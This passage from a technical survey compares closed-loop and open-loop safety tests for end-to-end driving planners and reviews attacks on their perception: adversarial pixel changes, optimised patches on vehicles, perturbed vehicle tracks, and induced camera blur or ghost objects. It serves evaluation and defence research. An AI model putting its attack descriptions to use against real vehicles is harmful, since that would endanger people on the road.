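- give the rates at 1, 2 and 3 seconds on nuScenes, nuScenes-val-R and Adv-nuSc, and the increase in percentage points next to any multiple
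- count collisions with the adversarial vehicle separately from all others
- give a 95% interval from resampled scenes or recordings, and use paired differences to compare planners
- train new models several times and report the spread
- for transfer tests, give the size of the pool and each planner's failure rate before filtering
- release the planned waypoints for every sample.

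## Testing in closed loop, where the planner's choices change the scene

Adv-nuSc can't show whether a planner would get out of danger, because the logged trajectory is safe in every scene. A program that blindly copied that trajectory would have a collision rate and an L2 error of zero.

A real planner doesn't receive the logged trajectory, but can often estimate it from the car's own motion. The image-free network of Li, Yu and colleagues did this well enough to match the best planners on ordinary nuScenes scenes. The ego vehicle moves the same way in Adv-nuSc, so the network might do well there too. Running it would be an easy way to measure how much of a good score depends on vision.

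Braking or swerving for a cut-in raises the L2 error, and braking in front of a tailgater that follows a fixed path can count as a collision. Seyam and colleagues trained copies of DiffusionDrive on the same scenes with different example responses. In Adv-nuSc's replay, the copy trained to always brake collided on 1.32% of paths, compared with 0.78% for a copy trained on paths generated by a diffusion model. In closed loop, the two crashed about equally often (33.1% and 34.3% of runs, respectively).

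### NeuroNCAP

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) built *NeuroNCAP*, a closed-loop test modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety star ratings. They reconstructed 14 nuScenes validation recordings with NeuRAD, a neural network that learns a 3D scene from recorded images and can render it from new positions.

A test run repeats four steps until the ego vehicle crashes or the scenario ends:

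1. NeuRAD renders the camera images from the ego vehicle's current position.
2. The planner turns these images into a path.
3. A linear-quadratic regulator, the type of controller that Challenger also uses, converts the path into steering and acceleration.
4. A kinematic bicycle model moves the ego vehicle. In the version that Ljungbergh and colleagues published in 2025, they add that it can't brake or accelerate harder than 6 m/s².

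Before a run, the software removes all moving road users from the scene. It then puts one vehicle back on a collision course, so that the ego vehicle would hit it after about four seconds at constant speed and steering. There are three types of threat:

- Stationary: the vehicle stands in the ego vehicle's lane, and the planner can brake or steer around it.
- Frontal: an oncoming vehicle has drifted into the ego vehicle's lane. Braking only softens the impact, so the planner has to steer.
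- Side: a vehicle crosses the road at a right angle. The planner can brake, or pass in front of it with a little steering and more speed.

Ljungbergh and colleagues designed each scenario by hand and ran it 100 times with small random changes to the other vehicle's position, heading and speed.

Four seconds is plenty of time to avoid a stationary threat. At 10 m/s, the ego vehicle starts about 40 m away and needs just over 8 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². The planner could do nothing for three seconds and still avoid the crash.

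Each run receives a score from 0 to 5:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max(0,\; 1 - v_i/v_r) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $v_i$ is the relative speed of the two vehicles at impact, and $v_r$ is what that speed would have been if the ego vehicle had done nothing. Suppose the vehicles drive toward each other at 10 m/s each, so that $v_r$ is 20 m/s. If the ego vehicle stops but the other vehicle still hits it at 10 m/s, $v_i$ is 10 m/s and the score is 2. The collision rate counts this run the same as any other collision, so the two measures can rank planners differently.

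Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD with and without a run-time collision correction. They used UniAD's own correction and built a similar one for VAD. They also tested a simple rule-based planner that drives at constant speed and brakes if UniAD detects an object in the ego vehicle's path less than two seconds ahead.

| Closed-loop collision rate | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
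|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no correction | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% | 88.6% |
| UniAD, with correction | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% | 68.7% |
| VAD, no correction | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% | 92.5% |
| VAD, with correction | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple braking rule | 9.6% | 100% | 100% | 69.9% |

Without the correction, both planners hit a parked car in about nine runs out of ten, although they had three seconds to avoid it. With the braking rule, UniAD's own detections were good enough to prevent most of those crashes.

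The correction lowered UniAD's collision rate by 20 points in this closed-loop test. In Sun and colleagues' open-loop evaluation on ordinary traffic, it had more than doubled the rate, which on its own would have led someone to switch the correction off.

Poor images probably don't explain the crashes. On the 14 unedited recordings, UniAD's detection score was 0.490 with real images and 0.489 with rendered ones, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. But this check covers only the recorded route. NeuRAD's images get worse when the ego vehicle leaves that route or comes very close to another object, and both happen when the planner swerves at the last moment.

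NeuroNCAP is also simpler than real traffic. The other vehicle follows a fixed path and doesn't react, there are no pedestrians, and no other moving car can block a swerve. Ljungbergh and colleagues describe a good result as necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

### HUGSIM: attackers that change their plan

In *HUGSIM*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) let the adversarial vehicle respond to the ego vehicle during the run. Their simulator uses Gaussian splatting to reconstruct more than 70 recordings from nuScenes and three other datasets. They inserted cars that other researchers had photographed from all sides, which avoids the missing surfaces that appear when a recorded car turns.

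The attacker regularly generates a set of drivable paths, predicts where the ego vehicle is heading from its current motion, and gives each path $i$ a cost:

$$C_i = \min_t \lVert e_t - a_{i,t} \rVert + \lambda N_i.$$

The first term is the smallest distance between the predicted ego position $e_t$ and the attacker's position $a_{i,t}$. $N_i$ is the number of other inserted vehicles that the attacker would come too close to, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that number. The attacker takes the path with the lowest cost or, for a milder attack, a random one from the best few. If the ego vehicle brakes early, the attacker can aim at its new position.

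HUGSIM scores each moment $t$ of the drive and then the whole run:

$$h_t = \text{NC}_t \cdot \text{DAC}_t \cdot \frac{w_1\,\text{TTC}_t + w_2\,\text{COM}_t}{w_1 + w_2}, \qquad \text{HD-Score} = R_c \cdot \bar{h}.$$

NC stands for no collision and DAC for staying on the drivable area. The formula multiplies by both, so if either is zero, the score for that moment is zero. TTC reflects the time left before a possible collision, COM is comfort, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights. $\bar{h}$ is the average score over the run and $R_c$ is the share of the route completed, so a planner can't score well by staying still.

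Easy scenarios contain static scenes or replayed traffic, and medium ones add ordinary obstacles such as a car that stops suddenly. Hard and extreme scenarios include aggressive vehicles, which re-plan more often at the extreme level. Besides UniAD and VAD, Zhou, Lin and colleagues tested Latent TransFuser (LTF), a camera-only version of the planner that KING attacked. These are the HD-Scores, out of 1, for the nuScenes scenes alone:

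| Planner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.589 | 0.378 | 0.365 | 0.168 |
| VAD | 0.348 | 0.132 | 0.204 | 0.158 |
| LTF | 0.616 | 0.307 | 0.226 | 0.171 |

The averages over all four datasets are harder to interpret, because unfamiliar streets and cameras also lower them. UniAD scored only 0.047 in the easy scenarios from KITTI-360, a German dataset with narrow streets and many parked cars.

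All three planners score about the same at the extreme level. They may be equally bad at handling these scenarios, or many of the scenarios may leave the ego vehicle no escape. Zhou, Lin and colleagues don't describe checking whether an escape exists, so it's unclear what score a perfect driver would get.

Newer planners still score low on HUGSIM. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports an HD-Score of 30.1 out of 100 over 436 scenarios for a planner that was not trained on HUGSIM. UniAD scores about 29 if its averages at the four levels are weighted by the same scenario counts. The comparison is rough because the set of scenarios may have changed since 2024 and UniAD's averages give each dataset equal weight.

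### Attacks based on a first run

Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, presented a platform that runs each traffic scene twice. In the first run, the planner drives among recorded traffic and the software saves its path. A forecasting model then proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle. The software selects the one with the highest value of

$$p_i\,c_i^{\,w_c}\,e^{-w_j J_i},$$

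where $p_i$ is the path's probability, $c_i$ is larger the earlier the path collides with the saved ego path, and $J_i$ measures jerky motion. The weights $w_c$ and $w_j$ balance aggression against smoothness. In the second run, the vehicle follows the selected path while the planner drives again. This resembles CAT, but the planner receives generated camera images.

Geng and colleagues used over 500 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company. Their first composite score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The driving score is this composite multiplied by the share of the route completed.

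| Planner and measure | Recorded traffic | With adversarial vehicle | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, composite score | 0.721 | 0.430 | 40% |
| UniAD, driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 | 48% |
| VAD, composite score | 0.674 | 0.446 | 34% |
| VAD, driving score | 0.615 | 0.340 | 45% |

Both runs use the same image generator, so the drop is mainly due to the traffic. But the planners may not have detected that traffic accurately. When Geng and colleagues ran UniAD on nuScenes scenes redrawn by their generator, UniAD's mean average precision for detection was 18.5, compared with 37.9 on the real images. With normal detection accuracy, a planner might have avoided some of the crashes. Others may have been unavoidable, since the selection rule favours early collisions and doesn't require that the planner have a way to avoid them.

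*METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform that connects the CARLA simulator to real cars, so that commands from the simulation control them. It lists five supported commercial cars, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPENG. Testing with a real car could reveal effects that a bicycle model leaves out, such as brake delays, but the paper reports no planner results.

### When better replay scores don't mean fewer crashes

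Seyam and colleagues fine-tuned DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive on several kinds of generated scenes, then tested every version on Adv-nuSc and NeuroNCAP. The results for the fine-tuned versions are averages over three training runs.

| Extra training scenes | DiffusionDrive, Adv-nuSc | DiffusionDrive, NeuroNCAP | SparseDrive, Adv-nuSc | SparseDrive, NeuroNCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67% | 37.5% | 1.00% | 28.0% |
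| Recovery from small errors, no adversary | 0.86% | 34.7% | 0.94% | 23.8% |
| Scripted threats | 0.78% | 34.3% | 0.91% | 17.9% |
| Challenger-style | 0.63% | 38.8% | 0.87% | 19.1% |
| Attacks aimed at the planner | 1.02% | 19.2% | 0.86% | 12.2% |

Adv-nuSc counts planned paths and NeuroNCAP counts whole runs, so only the direction of change is comparable between them.

Training on Challenger-style scenes cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate by more than half on Adv-nuSc but not on NeuroNCAP, where it rose from 37.5% to 38.8%. That increase is well within the variation between training runs (a standard deviation of 4.5 points). Of the four fine-tuned versions of DiffusionDrive, the best on Adv-nuSc was the worst on NeuroNCAP, and vice versa.

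Seyam and colleagues conclude that results on Adv-nuSc don't track closed-loop safety for these planners. The DiffusionDrive results support this more than the SparseDrive results do. Both tests rank the SparseDrive versions in almost the same order, with only the scripted and Challenger-style versions swapping places. But the SparseDrive versions differ very little on Adv-nuSc, so some of this agreement may be luck.

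The type of scene probably matters as much as whether the loop is closed. In Adv-nuSc, the ego vehicle is safe if it follows its recorded trajectory, while in NeuroNCAP it crashes if it stays on course. Training on Challenger-style scenes teaches a planner to hold its course beside an aggressive vehicle, because the logged trajectory is used as the correct answer. That behavior is right for Adv-nuSc but often causes a crash in NeuroNCAP. Isolating the effect of closing the loop would require running the same scenes in both open and closed loop.

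This mismatch is smaller in a second case, from Theocharous and colleagues, because their CriticalScenes test also puts the ego vehicle on a collision course. They fine-tuned UniAD on 100 of their scenes and tested it on 20 others. Its open-loop collision rate at three seconds fell from 9.64% to 3.63%. The published rates fit 716 samples, so the number of colliding paths fell from 69 to 26. On NeuroNCAP, the collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD hit stationary vehicles less often (in 23.1% of runs instead of 33.1%) but did slightly worse against frontal and side threats.

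Part of UniAD's open-loop gain may not come from better avoidance of other vehicles. Before fine-tuning, its planned position after one second was on average 7.18 m from the reference on the critical scenes, compared with 0.84 m on ordinary nuScenes scenes. SparseDrive's error on the same critical scenes was 0.63 m. A 7 m error after one second looks more like a badly wrong speed than a poor response to a threat, perhaps because UniAD processed something in the converted data incorrectly. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.62 m, and correcting such a problem would also remove many collisions.

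SparseDrive showed the opposite pattern. Its open-loop collision rate on the 20 scenes fell by less than a third, from 10.82% to 7.69%, and its L2 error rose. But its closed-loop collision rate on NeuroNCAP almost halved, from 52.7% to 28.2%. For both planners, the size of the open-loop improvement poorly predicted the size of the closed-loop improvement.

### Why training without an adversary helped on Adv-nuSc

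The recovery scenes show the ego vehicle slightly off its normal path and are used to train the planner to return to it. They nearly halved DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Adv-nuSc, from 1.67% to 0.86%, even though they contain no adversarial vehicle.

One possible explanation is that DiffusionDrive adapted to generated images, though this is an inference that Seyam and colleagues did not test. MagicDrive-V2 generated the images for both the recovery scenes and Adv-nuSc. Seyam and colleagues trained only parts of the planning head, but the head could still have adapted to the unusual features that such images produce. This would also fit the fact that all four sets of training scenes lowered DiffusionDrive's rate on Adv-nuSc, whatever traffic they contained.

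This may not be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, redrawing ordinary scenes raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate by only 0.06 points in Xu and colleagues' test, while training on recovery scenes lowered it by 0.81 points. Image flaws would have to do much more damage in close passes than in calm traffic to account for that drop. Second, SparseDrive also trained on recovery scenes from the same generator, and its collision rate barely changed.

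The recovery scenes may have helped by teaching the planner to return to the normal path, which would tend to keep it near the logged trajectory. That trajectory is always safe in Adv-nuSc, and DiffusionDrive's L2 error there did fall, from 2.37 m to 1.53 m. Fine-tuning on calm, redrawn scenes with no recovery manoeuvres would help separate this effect from that of the redrawn images. If the collision rate fell just as much, the images would be the more likely cause.

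### Three collision rates for one planner

Three papers give very different NeuroNCAP results for SparseDrive without extra training. The highest is in *ImagiDrive* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which compares SparseDrive with its own planner.

| Source | Stationary | Frontal | Side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | 93.4% | 98.4% | 90.0% | 93.9% |
| Theocharous and colleagues | 56.3% | 69.0% | 32.8% | 52.7% |
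| Seyam and colleagues | At most 6.5% (inferred) | Not reported | Not reported | 28.0% |

Seyam and colleagues report an average score of 4.935 out of 5 for stationary threats. Each collision lowers a run's score by at least one point, so at most 6.5% of the runs can have ended in a collision. SparseDrive almost always avoided a parked car in their tests, but almost always hit it in those by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

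Weighting doesn't explain the gap, because the first two averages in the table are plain means of the three threat types, and Seyam and colleagues also weight the types equally. Weighting every run equally instead would change DiffusionDrive's 37.5% to 29.0%.

Run-time corrections are a more plausible cause. SparseDrive normally rejects candidate paths that it predicts would hit another vehicle, and switching this off could make it perform much worse. But Li, Zhang and colleagues label their SparseDrive result as using the model's original setting, and Seyam and colleagues say they ran the released planner with its own pipeline unchanged, so both tests probably included the rejection step. Theocharous and colleagues don't state whether they used it. The cause could also be the code that connects the planner to the simulator, for example if it passes on the car's speed or the driving command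 incorrectly.

Random variation is too small to matter here. Theocharous and colleagues used 2,000 runs per planner, and their 66.7% for UniAD is close to the 68.7% that Ljungbergh and colleagues found with the correction on. The two groups' results for each threat type also differ by no more than about two points. NeuroNCAP evidently gives repeatable results when two groups set up a planner the same way.

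Theocharous and colleagues' fine-tuned SparseDrive crashed in 28.2% of runs, no better than the 28.0% that Seyam and colleagues measured without fine-tuning. Until someone explains these results, it is safer to compare a fine-tuned planner only with the baseline from the same paper.

### The case for keeping open-loop tests

Open-loop tests take much less computation to repeat. The images in Adv-nuSc already exist, so testing another planner means running it once on 6,115 samples. In closed loop, the simulator has to render new images after every decision. Zhou, Lin and colleagues measured 2.6 images per second for NeuRAD on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Assuming ten rounds of six images for each of NeuroNCAP's 2,000 runs, rendering alone would take about 13 hours per planner. HUGSIM's renderer managed 89 images per second in the same comparison, so rendering is getting faster.

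Open-loop tests give every planner identical input, so researchers can make paired comparisons and rescore saved paths. In closed loop, the images differ as soon as two planners make different choices, and changing the rules for the controller or the attacker requires running everything again. The scoring code can still distort open-loop results, but that is easier to fix than an unexplained difference between simulator setups.

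Developers can therefore use Adv-nuSc as a first screen to find planners that often hit the adversarial vehicle before starting closed-loop runs, but a low collision rate does not justify skipping those runs. The cutoff for rejecting planners should also be loose. If Seyam and colleagues had kept only the version of DiffusionDrive with the lowest collision rate on Adv-nuSc, they would have chosen the one that crashed in 38.8% of NeuroNCAP runs and rejected the one that crashed in 19.2%.

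## Testing with corrupted perception of surrounding vehicles

The tests described so far put a badly behaved vehicle on the road, but others leave the traffic normal and corrupt the planner's estimate of it. Some of these imitate errors with natural causes, such as bad weather. In others, researchers deliberately create errors to find out how severe the consequences can be.

The relevance of a deliberate error to real roads depends on what an attacker needs to produce it. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the planner's weights (the numbers set in training) and can calculate which change to the input would do the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights and works from the planner's outputs, a similar network or a fixed disturbance. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving*, point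 out that pixel-by-pixel changes are infeasible on physical objects, so an attacker on the street needs a printed patch, a painted texture or a light source.

| Where the error enters | What the attacker needs | Realistic on a road? | Natural counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, from outside | Equipment that disturbs the camera | Possible, but hard to control precisely | Blur, rain, fog |
| Camera image, pixel by pixel | Access to the car's video feed, often the weights too | Only after breaking into the car | None |
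| Patch on a nearby vehicle | Usually the weights, and a vehicle to put it on | Possible, but viewpoint and light vary | Unusual paintwork or adverts |
| Past tracks of nearby vehicles | Access to the forecasting model and exact control of a nearby car | Demanding | Tracking errors, missed objects |
| Features passed between modules | The weights and access to the running computer | Hardly | None |

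Attacks on path scoring have no separate row because they also alter pixels in the camera image. They differ from the other camera attacks in the attacker's goal.

### Blur, interference and ghost objects

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested two planners, TransFuser and InterFuser, in closed loop in CARLA, disturbing their camera images while all other sensors worked normally. It simulated three disturbances: blur, which sound waves can cause by disrupting a camera's image stabiliser; coloured strips from electromagnetic interference; and ghost objects, faint patterns that make an object detector report things that aren't there. None requires access to the planner, but ghost objects require access to the digital images.

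The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. Without any disturbance, TransFuser scored 100 and InterFuser 74.2.

| Disturbance | TransFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th | InterFuser: every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
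| Ghost objects, weaker | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Ghost objects, stronger | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference, strongest | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Continuous blur clearly makes both planners unusable, and less frequent blur does less harm. The other rows are too irregular to interpret. All the results come from one 1,130 m route, and each score seems to come from a single run, because many are exact products of the penalties. A score of 36 fits two collisions with vehicles, and 70 fits one red light. A single chance event can therefore cut a score by a third or more. InterFuser did better under some disturbances than without any, because it drove so cautiously in the undisturbed run that it ran out of time.

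A planner can also score low without crashing. Under the strongest continuous interference, TransFuser committed no violations but completed only 0.26% of the route, about 3 m.

Sahu and colleagues attribute InterFuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which restricts the commands the network can give. That's plausible, but the two planners differ in other ways too.

### Detecting altered images

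Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that looks for inconsistencies between three cameras with overlapping views and between two consecutive frames. It labels each set of images as normal or as one of the three disturbances. It made no errors on 4,450 samples from a route it hadn't trained on, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

The detector's perfect result covers only the three disturbances it was trained on, used by attackers who didn't know it existed. The researchers also tried to detect altered images as anomalies, without training on examples of the disturbances. Blurred images partly stood out from normal ones, but images with ghost objects or interference did not. A detector of this kind could easily miss a new type of attack.

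An alarm also helps only if the car can then act safely without trustworthy cameras. Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car, but leave this to future work.

### Errors in the tracks of nearby vehicles

A forecasting model predicts where a vehicle will go from its last few positions, so a small position error can grow quickly. Suppose a simple model uses only the last two positions, half a second apart, and assumes constant velocity. If the latest position is wrong by $e$ metres sideways, the sideways speed is wrong by $2e$ metres per second, and the forecast $t$ seconds ahead is wrong by

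$$e + 2et = e(1 + 2t).$$

After three seconds, the error is seven times as large, so a 0.3 m mistake has become 2.1 m. That is more than half a lane width, and a car that is driving straight appears to be changing lanes. Learned models use more positions and can smooth out some of this error.

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched for the small errors in a vehicle's past positions that would most distort the forecast of its path. They shifted each position by at most 1 m and kept speed and acceleration within the range of ordinary traffic. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the forecast error rose by about 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the forecast moved by more than half a lane width.

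An attacker would need the model's weights, or at least repeated access to its outputs, to carry this out on a road. The attacker would also have to predict the surrounding traffic and have software steer a car exactly along the calculated path. The cameras would then locate the car correctly and only the forecast would be wrong, so the attack resembles a very mild form of adversarial driving. The same shifted positions can also represent tracking errors, which need no attacker, although real tracking errors would rarely be the worst possible.

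Later work made the attacks more realistic or reduced what the attacker needs. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, used a model of vehicle motion to keep the altered tracks drivable. Their attacks still raised the forecast error by more than 50% and, in simulation, led the self-driving car off the road or into other vehicles. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) criticises attacks that alter only the past. The altered track may end at a position and speed from which the vehicle couldn't make the turn it made in the recording, in which case the measured forecast error means little. The paper therefore alters the future path as well. *DTP-Attack* (2026) is a black-box method that needs only the model's final decisions. With shifts below 0.45 m, it multiplied the forecast error by 1.9 to 4.2. The survey *Safety in Embodied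 AI* (2026) also lists attacks that corrupt the map used by the forecasting model instead of the tracks.

As a defence, Zhang, Hu and colleagues smoothed the tracks and added random shifts to the training data, which reduced the forecast error under attack by 28%. They also flagged tracks whose acceleration varied unusually. Both methods could backfire when a vehicle really is driving aggressively. A sudden cut-in or hard braking also makes acceleration vary, so a real manoeuvre could be flagged, and smoothing the track would delay the forecast's response to it.

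### Removing vehicles that don't matter

Forecasts can also change when distant or parked vehicles disappear from the input, as happens when a detector misses them. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to mark every road user in Waymo recordings that could have influenced the driver. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five marked it. Even with this cautious rule, only 13% were relevant on average.

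They then deleted the irrelevant road users and ran three models that forecast the self-driving car's own path. Each model predicted six paths, and the error was the average distance between the best of them and the path actually driven. The deletions changed this error by 0.07 to 0.23 m on average, or 25% to 38% of its original size. The error changed little in most scenes, but in a few it changed by more than a metre.

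These are absolute changes, so they include many scenes in which the forecast improved. They show that the models are unstable, but not that they became 25% to 38% worse. Deleting nearly nine in ten road users is also drastic, since few training scenes are that empty. One of the models reacted less when fewer were deleted. Randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training made the models more stable, as did more training data. The most accurate model was not necessarily the most stable.

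Most of these studies measured forecasts rather than planned paths, and an end-to-end planner may be able to compensate for a bad track. Li, Liu and colleagues warn more generally that an error in one component need not cause the whole system to fail.

### Noise between the modules

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) altered the features themselves. To do this on the road, an attacker would need to control the car's computer while it drives, and could then change the steering command directly. The method is therefore more useful for training planners and finding fragile connections than for simulating real attacks.

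In adversarial training, the network learns from the most harmful inputs that the software can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, f_\theta(x_i, \delta_i)\big).$$

For each training sample $x_i$ with correct answer $y_i$, the inner step looks for the noise $\delta_i$, up to a size limit $\epsilon$, that causes the largest total error $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce that error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues added noise to the camera images and to the features between UniAD's modules, and rebalanced the modules' shares of the total error during training. They did much the same with VAD. These are the average L2 errors on nuScenes:

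| Planner | Clean images | Strongest standard attack |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, original | 1.08 m | 2.55 m |
| UniAD, after adversarial training | 1.28 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, original | 0.73 m | 1.35 m |
| VAD, after adversarial training | 1.08 m | 1.24 m |

The training cut UniAD's L2 planning error by 0.77 m under attack but raised it by 0.20 m on clean images. For VAD, it cut the error by only 0.11 m under attack but raised it by 0.35 m on clean images. The paper's summary lists an advantage of 5 to 10% over other training methods, but planning is measured only by L2 error, so it's unknown whether the trained planners would hit fewer vehicles. The VAD figures are also odd, because the trained version had a lower error under some weaker attacks (0.89 m) than on clean images.

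The connection from tracking to forecasting mattered most. Adding noise there during training helped more than adding it at any other single point, and performance suffered most when the researchers left out only that point. This fits the results for altered tracks.

They also ran both planners in closed loop in CARLA with a fixed noise pattern on the images. VAD's driving score fell from 37.7 to 25.6. After adversarial training, its score under the same attack was 35.4 according to the paper's table but 26.9 according to its text, so it is unclear whether training recovered most of the loss or only a little of it.

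### Changing which path gets the highest score

DiffusionDrive and several newer planners score a set of candidate paths and select the best. A small change in the scores can make the planner select a completely different path, such as one that drives on instead of stopping behind a car.

Let $m$ be the score of the selected safe path minus the score of an unsafe one. Suppose that changing the image features by an amount $\Delta$ moves any score by at most $L\Delta$. In the worst case, one score falls by that much and the other rises by as much, so the unsafe path cannot win as long as

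$$\Delta < \frac{m}{2L}.$$

*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to explain why such planners are vulnerable. The paper states that any larger change is enough to switch the path, but the bound only shows that a switch becomes possible. Experiments are needed to determine how easily it happens.

They attacked DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS on NAVSIM. GTRS chooses among thousands of fixed paths. NAVSIM uses real recordings and simulates a car driving each planned path. The planner doesn't receive new images during the drive, so the test is closer to open loop than to closed loop. The collision rate is the share of scenarios in which the ego vehicle is at fault for a collision.

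The digital attack changed each colour value of the front camera image by at most 8 out of 255 levels, which people hardly notice. The changes were chosen to increase the planned speed, push the path sideways or cause abrupt braking. The patch attack pasted a pattern onto the image of the nearest vehicle, 5 to 10 m away. Both attacks used the planner's weights.

| Planner | Clean images | Digital attack | Clean images, patch test | Random patch | Optimised patch |
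|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% | 50.7% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% | 45.0% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% | 25.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

The random patches, which served as a control, hardly changed the collision rates, so covering part of the vehicle doesn't cause the crashes. In a similar control for the digital attack, changes of the same size disturbed the image features as much as possible, regardless of the resulting path, and DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0%. Which pixels change and how they change therefore matter much more than how strongly they change.

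Bouzidi and colleagues also report attack success rates of up to 100%, but these rates aren't informative because any drop in a scenario's driving score, however small, counts as a success. By that measure, even the random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases.

The digital attack took one to two seconds per image to calculate, which is too slow for a moving car. However, a single pattern prepared in advance still gave DiffusionDrive a collision rate of 34.7%, compared with 44.3% for changes calculated separately for each image on the same recordings. An attacker would have more difficulty obtaining the planner's weights and access to its video feed.

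An attacker using a patch needs no access to the feed, but Bouzidi and colleagues never printed one. They also optimised each patch on the same recording they tested it on, whereas a real attacker wouldn't know the scene in advance, so the 13.6% is probably too high for a patch on a real car. According to *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), earlier physical attacks generally depend on fixed viewpoints or one specific task, which also limits them in traffic.

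Attacks without access to the target planner's weights were much less effective. A pattern made for DiffusionDrive had almost no effect on GTRS, and vice versa, probably because the two process images at different resolutions and with different networks. Some of the effect carried over within the GTRS family. A pattern made for GTRS-Dense raised GTRS-DP's collision rate from 5.1% to 11.4%, which fits an increase from four to nine collisions in 79 scenarios.

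Simple image filters were a weak defence. Smoothing the images lowered DiffusionDrive's collision rate under the digital attack from 44.3% to 27.2%. Filtering made almost no difference for the GTRS planners, and GTRS-Dense did slightly worse with it. Bouzidi and colleagues recommend training planners to keep larger margins between scores, or checking the selected path with fixed geometric rules, but they tested neither. A geometric check would need reliable positions for the surrounding vehicles, and it could fail along with the planner if it took them from the same altered images.

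### Snow, rain and fog

Natural disturbances do less damage because nobody has chosen them to exploit the network's weaknesses. As a simplified example, suppose an image has $n$ colour values that all affect a path's score equally strongly, and each changes by the same small amount. If every change pushes the score in the same direction, the effect grows in proportion to $n$. If the directions are random, most changes cancel out and the typical effect grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. DiffusionDrive's input image has about 786,000 colour values, so the chosen changes would have almost 900 times the effect of random ones. Real networks aren't this simple, and fog changes an image by far more than 8 levels out of 255, but the calculation explains why an almost invisible change can do more harm than bad weather.

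nuScenes-C adds 27 kinds of simulated disturbance to the nuScenes validation scenes, at five levels of severity. Song and colleagues tested planners on three of them. The table gives average open-loop collision rates, with the Adv-nuSc rates for comparison.

| Planner | Clean images | Snow | Rain | Fog | Adv-nuSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.08% | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.36% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.20% | 0.18% | 1.67% |
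| GraphWorld | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.16% | 0.17% | 0.74% |

SparseDrive's collision rate is about four times as high in bad weather as on clean images. The increase is 0.22 to 0.28 percentage points, less than a third of the increase on Adv-nuSc. As in the earlier snow test by Li, Yu and colleagues, calm traffic probably keeps much of the damage to perception from causing collisions.

The tests also leave out some dangers of bad weather. The simulated snow changes the images but not the tyres' grip, and the recorded drivers behave as they did in the original weather.

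### Why robustness to one disturbance need not carry over

DiffusionDrive collides less than SparseDrive in all three kinds of weather but more on Adv-nuSc. The reversal is clearest in fog. If these rates are averages over waypoints, as the Adv-nuSc rates appear to be, the two planners' three-second rates differ by roughly 85 overlaps in fog and 35 in snow, and a few dozen paths could account for the difference in snow. GraphWorld does best in both tests, but a good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

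The planners can rank differently even under two attacks on the same camera. The digital attack raised GTRS-DP's collision rate by 39 percentage points, the largest increase among the four planners, while the patch raised it by only 1.3 points, the smallest.

Some evidence suggests that robustness to one kind of corruption can carry over to another. The adversarially trained UniAD of Zhang, Wang and colleagues also had an L2 error that was 0.15 m lower on average under six natural disturbances, including snow, frost and low contrast. Both these disturbances and the training noise corrupt the planner's input without changing the correct path, so training against one could plausibly help with the other.

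An aggressive vehicle can change which path is correct. A planner that barely uses the images will look robust to fog, patches and missing detections, but it will hit a car that stops in its lane. A small increase in collisions under corrupted perception is therefore a good sign only if the planner also responds to other vehicles when the images are clean.

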